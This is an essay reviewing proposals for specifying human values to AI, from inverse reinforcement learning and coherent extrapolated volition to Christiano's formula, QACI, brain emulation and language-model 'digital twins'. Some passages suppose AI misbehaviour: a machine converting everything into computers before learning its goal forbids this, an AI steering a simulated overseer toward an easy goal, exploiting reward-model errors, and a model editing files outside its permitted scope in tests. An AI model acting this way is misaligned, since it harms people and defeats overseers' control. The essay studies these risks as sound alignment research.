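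People often don't plan as the standard models assume. Many would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow but prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when people discount the future this way, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward function to determine the best policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far a person can depart from each standard model before the machine draws the wrong conclusions. Programmers could use such results to check whether a model is accurate enough, but they would still need independent evidence about how people plan.

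For some purposes a machine doesn't need the exact rewards. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers interactions in which each player's best move depends on the other's, and aims only for a reward function that leads to nearly the same strategic behaviour as the true one. Even such a function can be impossible to find when the machine observes only one fixed pair of strategies. The method also assumes that some of the players are close to optimal.

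More data of the same kind may not help either, as *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves for records of a person's life. Suppose the woman has kept a diary for fifty years without mentioning what should happen to it when she dies. She might want her family to burn it or to publish it, and the diary would read the same either way. If a method that uses only the diary chooses burning with probability q, it is right with probability q if she wants the diary burned and 1 − q if she wants it published, so in at least one of these cases it is wrong at least half the time. Fifty more years of similar entries wouldn't change that, but a reliable answer from her about what she wants would.

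## Defining values by what a simulated person would say

The woman with the pear tree could tell a machine what to do with her diary, but she can't answer a question about every plan the machine considers, and she would get some of the answers wrong. Several theorists therefore want programmers to define a machine's goal as whatever a person, or humanity as a whole, would conclude after thinking properly, and to leave the machine to work out what that is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a goal that refers to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Muehlhauser and Helm also recommend theories of this kind.

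Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* considers a person whose utility function probably has no simple specification, and who wouldn't know the specification even if there were one. It defines the utility of a world, in one sentence, as how good that person would judge the world to be after an idealised process of reflection. The sentence is 83 characters long in English, about a seventh of the length of Frankena's list of intrinsic goods. Like the list, it leaves a lot to the reader, who has to know which person it refers to and what makes a process of reflection ideal.

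### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". The gap between decision and volition is much wider if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the question is how to program a safe AI. He would need years of education to answer, and that education could lead him to any of several answers.

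Under the proposal, a machine starts with a model of every living person's mind, built from a complete brain scan or something rougher. It then estimates what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had grown up further with others. In principle, the estimate approximates what a mind would conclude if it were given new knowledge and a year to think, or what it would come to believe over fifty years. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. Examining his mind shows that he really hates Steve and believes hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him, so the machine leaves it out of his volition.

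Three quantities limit how much the machine may rely on an estimate of what a person would conclude. Spread is how unpredictable the conclusion is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. The machine then looks for agreement between people, and a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity can outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%. It needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, the machine shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

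Within two days of writing this, Yudkowsky decided that such rules were part of one guess about a pleasant future, and that the process should first work out what people would want to replace it with. Its output would be a piece of code that humanity would want to run, which might be a different AI or no AI at all, and which need not contain anyone's utility function. The programmers would therefore only have to make the first version good enough to work out what that replacement should be. Yudkowsky himself would prefer a small set of background rules to a machine that optimises every detail of people's lives, and under such rules the woman could decide about the tree herself.

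The instruction fits in one English sentence, but nobody has written the code for it. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary programming is hopeless for this task and expects that programmers would have to teach it to a generally intelligent AI. He also warns that a program called a volition-extrapolator may not extrapolate anyone's volition, since it could replace Fred with a potted plant and decode the waving of its leaves.

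### Christiano's formula

Eight years later, the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to state such a goal mathematically in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He says the result doesn't adequately solve the problem of controlling AI, but that to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes it in two steps, first a mathematical model of one human brain and then an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good.

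The LessWrong discussion of the proposal, *formalizing value extrapolation*, gives some of the details. The data are recordings of a person's brain activity, and the formula defines the person as the model that a brute-force search would find to explain them. The formula then gives this simulated person a computer with unlimited power. At the end the person outputs a single number, which the AI tries to maximize.

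An AI can raise a number that a formula has already fixed, because the simulated person can use the unlimited computer to simulate the outside world, including the AI, and then report a high number if the AI behaves well there. This works because the simulated AI will decide as the real one does. Nobody has to write out V, the person's utility function, even inside the simulation. The simulated person could also reward the AI for replacing itself with a better design.

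One participant worried that the AI would then act to get the simulated person to settle on an easy goal. The reply was that the person shouldn't simulate the AI until it was safe. That helps only if the person sees the danger in time, so the proposal depends on picking somebody careful.

### Questions, answers and real people

Tamsin Leake's later proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), doesn't require a brain scan. A researcher saves a file of distinctive data on her computer, then saves a second file after an interval, perhaps a week. A formula identifies the two files within a mathematical description of the physical world. The machine has to work out what the second file would have contained if the first had held a question, such as which utility function an AI should have. The calculation includes the researcher's brain only as part of the physical world during that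 interval.

A week is a short time for moral philosophy, but the researcher's answer can include notes that become part of the next question. A chain of a million one-week intervals would add up to about 19,000 years of work, and the last answer would be a utility function. Each interval starts with the same researcher on the same morning, so she never spends more than a week on the problem and has to rely on notes from earlier versions of herself, whom she can't ask questions.

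Christiano has moved towards real people too. He later raised concerns that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about a definition as abstract as his 2012 formula, and that a hypothetical person in such unusual circumstances might reach bad conclusions. His newer version relies on predictions about people living in the real world under the AI's protection, who can pass decisions on to slightly later and wiser people. Ideally, each person would only say what they want their own future to be like.

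He admits that this has a flaw. Suppose people at the end of the chain realise that something went wrong long before they were born. They may prefer not to report it, because the AI would then choose a different course and they would never exist.

### Running a brain

Whole brain emulation would copy a brain in enough detail to run it as a program. The emulated person could do AI safety research at high speed, or take the place of the AI. A LessWrong post in 2010 recommended this as a shortcut. It argued that the world already has many fairly stable and sane intelligences, so speeding them up looks easier than designing a friendly one from scratch. The post compared trusting an AI that the world's best scientists had examined with uploading a thousand engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and businessmen. If a few of the thousand turned out to be sociopaths, the others could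 stop them.

The main critic in the comments accepted that emulations would start with human preferences but doubted that they would keep them. Making an emulation more intelligent without changing what it wants is very hard, and without a theory of preferences nobody could tell whether an upgrade had changed its preferences. An emulation that came to want something slightly different would also have no reason to change back.

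A simple model shows why that last point matters. Suppose each upgrade shifts an emulation's values by one unit in a random direction. The values will typically be about 10 units from where they started after 100 upgrades, and about 100 after 10,000. But if each upgrade also removed half the drift so far, the values would typically stay about 1.2 units from where they started, regardless of the number of upgrades.

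A defender replied that human preferences have changed over the centuries and that few people consider this a loss. He admitted that emulation could go badly wrong, but said a perfect method might arrive too late to be useful. The two disagreed partly because they meant different things by "preference". The critic meant a fixed standard that already covers how a person would want her wishes to develop, so any drift from it was bad by definition. The defender meant the messy wishes people actually have. Once they had sorted this out, they still disagreed about how likely it was that people could use emulations safely.

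Other participants pointed out that power corrupts people, and that the emulations that copied themselves fastest might crowd out the rest. One participant defended emulation, arguing that a copy that works at all will probably have roughly the original's motives, whereas the designers of a new kind of AI can always trade some safety for speed.

The critic's argument is strong against a long series of upgrades but much weaker against unmodified emulations. Emulations also have an advantage over ordinary people, because their makers can keep the original file. A fresh copy of the original could review each upgrade and reject any that strayed too far from the starting point, which would supply the missing correction. This would work until the upgraded mind became too strange for the original to judge.

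### Reasoning about an answer without computing it

An emulation has to run, but the other proposals only define an answer, and a machine can learn about that answer without computing it in full. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's goal to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define and far too large to count. Mathematicians know that about one in $9 \times 10^{29}$ of the numbers below that limit is prime, but they don't know whether the total is odd or even. Similarly, a machine might be nearly certain that a decent person who reflected for centuries would still oppose torture, but have no idea whether she would keep the pear tree.

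Christiano relies on this distinction. If an AI can reason at least as well as people, it can reach any conclusion about the formula that they can, and it will avoid whatever they already suspect the formula would rate as bad. It could start on weak hardware and improve its estimates later.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion tested this argument by altering the formula. Suppose the programmers replace the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash of them, a string from which nobody can feasibly recover the original data. The formula now specifies a search through all possible recordings until one produces that hash, and then continues as before. It defines the same goal, and people who know where the hash came from can still predict that the goal rules out torture. But an AI that had only the formula couldn't tell that the goal had anything to do with people.

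The hash doesn't make the specification shorter. If it were much shorter than the compressed recordings, many different recordings would match it, and the search would probably stop at a wrong one. The example shows that two specifications of the same length can define the same goal but differ completely in how much a machine can infer from them. Defenders hope that an AI would connect the formula with the people it can see, and learn about the simulated person by watching or questioning the real one. One of them called this the "sketchy" part, because the AI would have to draw conclusions about a piece of mathematics from observations of the world.

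An AI that could find the answer only by running the whole process might convert everything within reach into computers. Participants called such a machine "eventually friendly", because it might destroy the present world before discovering that its goal forbade this. One replied that an AI clever enough to take over the world to satisfy a formula would also be clever enough to do it without destroying anything. He was more worried that, with a realistic amount of computing power, it would never manage to do anything.

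### Harm to simulated people

Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for wrongs done to minds inside a computer. For example, a machine might create vast numbers of conscious simulations to study human psychology, then delete them. He holds that a sufficiently accurate brain emulation would be conscious. If so, simulating eight billion people through fifty years of growth, a thousand times over to measure how much the results vary, would create 400 trillion years of conscious experience.

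Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say that a morally acceptable course of AI development should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Simulated advisers make it hard to avoid both, because a more detailed simulation gives a better account of what people want but is also more likely to merit moral consideration itself.

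Yudkowsky replies that people imagine one another all the time without creating new people. A ban on conscious simulations might limit how well a machine could predict an individual, but the machine could still predict whole populations. He imagines one that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something. Statistics can support such confidence. If all the machine knows about each of eight billion people is that they have an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the share who agree will almost certainly fall within a few thousandths of a percentage point of 80%. But if the model is wrong about everyone in the same way, a large population won't correct the error.

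This reply suits coherent extrapolated volition, which looks for what people have in common, but it doesn't help a machine that needs to learn about one woman's tree. Yudkowsky also worries that the ban could bias the results. For example, the machine might be unable to predict which simulations people would decide are conscious.

### Centuries in a strange place

The simulated person in Christiano's formula has to stay sane, honest and interested for a very long time. A commenter imagined kidnapping someone, locking him in a box and telling him to spend the rest of his life deciding whether to cure another man's cancer. After ten years he might be mentally ill and might give the wrong answer out of spite, and a perfect simulation of him would do the same.

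A defender answered that this prisoner would have unlimited computing power, so he could begin by building himself a pleasant place to live and filling it with colleagues, perhaps copies of himself or other people. The commenter thought this created new problems. Early choices about the surroundings would affect later ones, and the final answer might depend on chance events in the first week. The prisoner might also create an attractive companion and never work on the question. Another participant thought no single person could build a productive society of simulated people and keep both its values and his own from drifting.

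The defender also acknowledged that anyone who woke up beside an infinitely powerful computer would realise they were in a hypothetical situation. This might change their views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter, which could influence their answer.

QACI's short intervals avoid loneliness and madness, but a mistake in the notes can still pass down the chain. Yudkowsky's proposal has more safeguards. When spread and muddle are too great, his young AI leaves the question open, calls a programmer or shuts itself down instead of guessing. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and answer only yes or no. The judge's job would be hard because Yudkowsky expects any good future to contain something that horrifies people today, just as an American from 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America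 of 2000, including some of the improvements.

### Finding the right mind

A precise formula can also pick out the wrong thing. Christiano's search is for a model that explains some brain recordings, but many models could explain the same recordings and still predict different answers to questions the person never considered during the scan. A model that fitted a day of data might poorly predict what the person would say after three centuries.

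QACI has to find two files in a description of the whole universe. Even with $10^{30}$ places to look, a random 140-bit string has less than one chance in a trillion of appearing by accident, so chance matches are not much of a problem. Deliberate copies are more troublesome. If the researcher's computer makes backups, the formula has to specify which copy to change. If it changed the wrong one, she would still see the original file and respond to that instead of the intended question.

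Coherent extrapolated volition includes everyone, so it doesn't have to find a particular person, but it does have to specify what to extrapolate. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult. The expectation that it will grow up comes from its genes and parents, and a machine that extrapolated only what was in the baby's mind might turn it into a "super-infant". Most parents would not consider this helping the baby, even though the machine had read the baby's mind correctly.

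### Which idealised self has authority

Even if the machine finds the right mind, harms nobody and computes without error, Carlsmith doubts that there has to be a fact about which answer is correct. If people had a slot in their brains containing a utility function, we could improve a person's knowledge and intelligence, check that the function hadn't changed, and trust the result. He thinks people have no such slot. Their values are supposed to be whatever the idealisation produces, so nobody can test an idealisation by checking whether it preserved them.

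Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the universe with patterns of light that bounce between tiny mirrors. He can't explain why, except that it is a bit like happiness, and he says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. The ordinary Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong.

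His smaller examples are harder to dismiss as science fiction. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. If an altruist's idealisation includes reading it, she will become an egoist and think the book opened her eyes; otherwise she will remain an altruist and regard it as brainwashing. We could exclude any influence that would have worked whatever its message, but that would also exclude a person's love for her home town, since she would have loved a different town if she had grown up there.

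Yudkowsky lets people choose the procedure by saying that the machine should extrapolate them as they wish it to. Using their present wishes would build their present mistakes and conflicts into the procedure, but the machine can't work out their idealised wishes without already having a way to idealise them. Yudkowsky recognises this circularity, and says that nobody can ask what definition of the made-up word "flongy" they would choose if they were flongier. He therefore starts from terms that he thinks he can define independently, such as knowing more and thinking faster, and lets the result revise the procedure. But different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. Yudkowsky doesn't mind this, as long as people end up somewhere good.

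Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have no automatic authority, but that people can decide how much to give them. This is a serious objection to the idea that idealisation reveals a person's true values. It is less of a problem for a programmer, who may need only a procedure whose results people would be glad to live with. If the altruist would accept either future, the programmer can choose between them. If she would hate one of them, her present opinion of the novel is a good reason to leave it out.

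### How long the instruction has to be

The proposals put different amounts of information into the specification itself.

| Proposal | What the programmers write | What the machine needs access to | Does a mind have to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | One English sentence, so far without code | Models of everyone's mind | No, if estimates are good enough |
| Christiano's 2012 formula | A formula and recordings of one brain | Evidence about what that person would conclude | No, and nobody could run it in full |
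| QACI | A formula and a way to find two files | A model of the world that contains the files and their author | No, if the machine can predict the answers |
| Whole brain emulation | Instructions to scan a brain and run it | The scan, about 470 terabytes for wiring and connection strengths | Yes |

Suppose the mind-size thesis is true and the woman's values take 470 terabytes to describe. Identifying her among eight billion living people still takes only 33 bits. A machine with access to everyone's minds can compute her utility function from those 33 bits and J, the rule for reading values off a mind. J now has to include the chosen idealisation.

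The programmers still have to write J, and nobody has done it yet. Arbital lists as unsolved the problem of finding a simple rule that takes in observations of people and returns their true values. Some of the choices in J take very few bits to specify. If programmers ran an extrapolation, disliked the result and tried a different version, Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. He thinks they should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen, even though that would give them only 4 bits.

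## What language models trained on human text already capture

In one of Yudkowsky's 2007 examples, a machine told to get someone's mother out of a burning building throws her out of it. Current language models don't recommend this when people describe the fire to them, although nobody has given them a rule against it. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, then train it further to give helpful answers. In the process, the model learns a great deal about what people want without access to anybody's brain. Nobody has managed to write J, the rule for reading values off a mind, but the model may therefore already do part of what J is meant to do.

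### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, used GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, to criticise the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares worked. Barnett accepts that they never expected an advanced AI to have trouble understanding people, but says they did expect trouble with what he calls value identification. Solving it would give programmers a function for evaluating how good any outcome is, which they could inspect and use. An AI that merely understands values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent.

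Barnett thinks GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, at least when someone describes them in text. He expected that programmers would soon be able to ask a later model about any outcome and treat its answers as an adequate "human value function".

As evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard, Barnett cites Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares also used the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron because the instruction leaves out everything else Mickey cares about. Barnett doesn't expect near-future AI systems to fail this way. He concludes that the complexity of value only shows that a machine should learn values instead of having programmers write them out. He guesses that MIRI expected machines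 to master language too late for anyone to have time to use it.

One objection is that the judgement of an average person isn't good enough for a machine with great power. Barnett replies that the essay on wishes sets no higher standard, since it refers to the judgements "you would make". But some people in this debate use "human values" to mean the answers people give now, while others mean what people would conclude after the long reflection that coherent extrapolated volition tries to predict. GPT-4's answers are good evidence that a machine can learn human values in the first sense, but much weaker evidence that it can learn them in the second.

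### Knowing and wanting

Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought, since 1996, that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. In his view, complexity makes it harder to get human values into a machine's preferences, which is a different task from getting them into its predictions. Programmers with a perfect description of what people want would still need a way to make the machine pursue it.

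Another participant restated the dispute in terms of bits, in a summary Barnett called reasonably accurate. It said that human values are a small target, so a machine won't come to care about them by luck, but that "call GPT and ask it what's good" is a very short instruction that points at roughly the right place. Bensinger replied that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers is just as short. Others thought this comparison unfair because a stranger would know nothing about the decision, take too long, and be less intelligent than the machine. They argued that a language model built into the machine could share all its knowledge and judge each decision as it came up.

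According to the most useful comment in that discussion, what matters is the complexity of the goal given the machine's model of the world. Suppose a machine looks after the woman with the pear tree, and its developers reward it whenever she says she is pleased. If it has a good model of her, it has one concept for the garden she wants and another for whatever makes her say she is pleased. Either concept can be specified in a few bits, and both fit every example in which she told the truth. Even if a thousand goals fitted the examples equally well, 10 bits would be enough to single out the right one. The developers would still have to find a way to supply those 10 bits, because the machine's knowledge of the woman doesn't provide them.

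Defenders of MIRI's position add that the world corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad goals. A machine that is wrong about chemistry will fail at many tasks, but one with bad goals can still be excellent at chemistry. Critics answer that developers choose what to reward, so they can penalise bad goals as well as false beliefs. This works in situations that developers can create and grade, but it does not distinguish between the two gardens above unless someone thinks of a case in which they differ.

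As one commenter pointed out, developers can turn a language model's knowledge into behaviour by starting a reward model from a copy of it, so that the reward model begins with everything the language model has learned about people. The remaining danger is that the system will exploit the reward model's errors, as in the experiments on imperfect rewards.

Some participants doubted that anyone can tell whether a model only predicts human preferences or also has them. One said that a whole brain emulation would convince him that a machine cared about something, but that current models are too unlike a brain to convince him. Another thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that what matters is whether they would keep caring under heavy optimisation, in new situations and alongside other goals. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Barnett grants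 that GPT-4's ethical behaviour could be fake, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises in the natural way, as a person's would.

Suppose a developer tells a model to work only on certain files, and in tests the model sometimes changes others. If the model can explain the instruction correctly, teaching it more about what people want probably won't be enough to fix the problem. A model can also overstep because it misreads an unclear instruction, which would be a failure of knowledge. To tell which happened, testers would have to check what the model took its limits to be each time it crossed them.

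### Predicting a crowd and predicting a person

Barnett judged GPT-4 mostly by conversation, but researchers have since measured how well language models predict people. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues started with a language model of 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They trained it further on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) criticise the work in *Not Even Wrong*, but acknowledge that Centaur outperformed every specialised model that psychologists had built for a single task. Centaur also made good predictions for people and tasks outside its training data.

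Predicting what people tend to do is easier than predicting what one person will do. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two people who have similar backgrounds. Asked how much they feel a lack of control, one answers 2 out of 7 and the other answers 4. A model given only their backgrounds might predict 3 for both, while one given more information about them might predict 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases, but the second model correctly predicts which person feels less in control. Researchers therefore report a correlation across people as well as an accuracy.

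Peng and colleagues tested "digital twins", language models that each imitate a particular person using that person's answers to over 500 questions. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

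Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's on the question's scale, and random answers would score 0.629. The 500 answers barely improved accuracy over the demographic facts. They raised the correlation more, although it stayed low. The twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. They also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Other models did little better, and twins based on Centaur did worse.

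*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported better results. An AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each, and a language model read each transcript and answered questions as that person. The first version of the paper reported that the simulations predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as well as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In 2026 Park and colleagues published new figures from Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. They removed questions that overlapped with the interviews, leaving 150.

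| How the answers were predicted | Correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With both interview and survey answers, the simulation agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. This reverses the pattern Peng and colleagues found. The newer model and the questions may each explain part of the difference, since a life story probably reveals more about someone's politics and religion than about how they will react to an unfamiliar study.

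The transcripts averaged 6,491 words, which is about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes, at one bit per character. With a language model supplying the rest of the information, those 4.5 kilobytes closed nearly half of the gap between the demographic guess and the person's own consistency. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, so about 1,300 words produced roughly three-quarters of the gain. A list of the 150 answers would be shorter, at a few hundred bits, but it would not cover a 151st question. The interviews also helped to predict people's personality scores, which suggests that they gave the model more general information about those people. This fits the earlier suggestion that K(V|shared concepts) might be small, at least for common attitudes.

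Other tests give mixed results. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a German household survey with more than 900 questions. The correlation on held-back questions was 0.59, three times the figure from Peng and colleagues, but the survey covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, where one answer can often be inferred from another. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had several older models fill in a personality questionnaire after reading a person's social-media posts. The posts did not consistently help. The models did best with people near the middle of each scale and often gave moderate answers for people at the extremes.

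Models do much better with whole populations. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares predicted and actual survey results. On new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 0.033, meaning that about 3% of the predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real totals. Such a model would suit a machine that looks for what most people agree on, but would be less useful to one that has to make a specific decision, such as what to do about a single pear tree.

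### Moral judgements and unfamiliar questions

Errors about a person's attitudes matter more if they are always in the same direction. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. The twins were worst at distinguishing between people on political questions and on questions where one answer makes the person look good. A machine that learned values from the twins might learn an overly flattering picture of people.

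Park and colleagues also ran five published experiments on the simulations, including one on how a person's apparent intentions affect the blame they receive. The simulations predicted well which experiments would have large effects, with a correlation of 0.92 across the five. But even with interviews and survey answers, they typically exaggerated the effects by a factor of 4.9. They seem to capture which considerations matter to people's judgements, but not how much each one matters. A specification needs both, as the example with two goods showed.

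The same study included games with real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The interviews didn't help predict choices in these games. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the simulations with interviews and survey answers had an error of 0.29. When people repeated the games two weeks later, using their new choices to predict their original ones gave an error of 0.21. The simulations chose the most profitable option too often. This failure to predict choices is a serious gap for value learning, because what people give up for others is better evidence of what they want than what they say in an interview.

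Novel questions are harder to study because a model may have read about a famous experiment during training. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but none in a new one, while the people showed it in both. Success on familiar moral dilemmas may therefore overstate how well a model would do in situations nobody has written about. Yudkowsky worries most about such situations, because a powerful machine could create them.

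### Whether prediction counts as simulation

Someone who thinks values require simulation could argue that a model good enough to predict a person is effectively simulating her. Orr and colleagues argue the opposite about Centaur, which they call a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". It contains no account of how memory or attention works. They say it could equally well learn to predict creatures whose memories grew stronger with time, which no serious theory of the human mind allows. According to another critique, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's internal representations do seem to have moved closer to human patterns during training, though a very different process could also produce some resemblance of this kind.

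A language model can predict a person's answer without going through the same mental steps. Park and colleagues give a small example. Someone mentions in an interview that she is a student, and a survey later asks whether she has a supervisor at work. The model infers that a full-time student probably has no job and so no supervisor, whereas the student remembers that she doesn't have one.

Park and colleagues also trained a second model, with 27 billion parameters, on other participants' interviews and survey answers, and it predicted 75.2% of the answers correctly. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 54 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the 59 terabytes that a brain's synapses could hold. Most of those 54 gigabytes have nothing to do with any one participant. This is good evidence that a machine can predict many ordinary judgements without a copy of the mind that makes them, but weaker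 evidence about V, which has to cover outcomes far stranger than the options in a questionnaire.

To predict a person's judgements more accurately, a model may have to represent more of what makes them different from other people's. It still wouldn't need to represent details that don't affect her judgements, such as the telephone numbers she knows. If "effectively simulating" her only means giving the judgements she would give, then specifying her values requires simulating her by definition, but that doesn't determine how long the specification must be.

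### Constitutions in plain English

Some developers now write down how they want a model to behave. In 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that describes in ordinary English the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the document in training. In it, the company tells Claude to be honest, for instance, without defining honesty in terms of atoms or brain states.

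This is a case of conditional complexity, the length of a description for a reader who already has some of the information. A constitution of 25,000 words, or about 150,000 characters, would take less than 20 kilobytes at one bit per character. The 54-gigabyte model, which supplies the meaning of every word, would be nearly three million times as long. In a language from which no other text survived, the same constitution would be just as long but would specify nothing, and the Golem Genie could do no more with it than with Frankena's list.

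A short document can have a large effect on a model that already has the concepts it uses, but any errors in those concepts carry over. If the model's concept of kindness includes a little too much flattery, an instruction to be kind will make the model a little too flattering. Developers can add a sentence about flattery once they notice the problem. Each addition takes only a few dozen bits, because the model also has a concept of flattery.

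In the discussion of Barnett's argument, Yudkowsky said he would not want to put a model's picture of how humans talk about morality in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather have the superintelligence value things like corrigibility (accepting correction) and having a low impact on the world. He argued that these are not ordinary human values and so aren't in the training text. Someone pointed out in reply that people write about such ideas, including in that discussion, so a model can learn them there. The reply seems right about definitions, but the training text has few examples of a powerful agent accepting correction it could have resisted, so a model has less to learn from than it does for kindness.

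The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant also changes the information in the model, or at least what appears in its output. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested many models on Psych-201, a large collection of transcripts from behavioural experiments. This training consistently made the models worse at predicting human choices, whatever their size or developer. Giving the models information about a participant didn't improve their predictions for that person. A developer might therefore need one model to predict what people want and another to act on those predictions.

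### Preferences as the wrong target

Anthropic's document mainly describes how an assistant should behave and doesn't try to list what each user wants. Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors defend a similar approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that preferences leave out much of what values contain. If two sisters want to keep a pear tree, one out of loyalty to their father and the other for the shade, both rank the garden with the tree above the garden without it. But if the tree dies, the first might want to plant a cutting from it, while the second might be happy with a parasol. A machine given only their rankings couldn't determine what to offer either of them.

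They also doubt that people can always rank the things they value. Someone choosing between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may find that neither option is better and that the two aren't equally good. Any utility function would have to score one option higher or both the same, and neither would match that person's judgment.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* builds on this criticism with a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. It also warns about developers' growing use of language models in place of human judges to train and evaluate other models. This could leave people with fewer ways to dispute the values a system ends up with. The same worry applies to Barnett's proposal if programmers stop checking the answers against what people say.

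Zhi-Xuan and co-authors propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. People already rely on each other in this way. The woman can hire a gardener without describing her utility function. He needs to know what gardeners may and may not do, what she has asked for, and when to check with her before cutting something down. Most of this is public knowledge that appears many times in a language model's training text, and she can supply the private details a little at a time.

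The standards for a role are much simpler to specify than all of a person's values. The standards for a gardener don't grow longer when a client has more memories, and a gardener who isn't trying to maximise anything doesn't need to know most of her values. He does still need to find out some of her preferences to do the job well. This approach also depends on the role already existing. People worked out what to expect of gardeners over centuries of hiring them, but they have no such experience with superintelligence, and a negotiated standard for its job would have to cover decisions that no human professional has faced.
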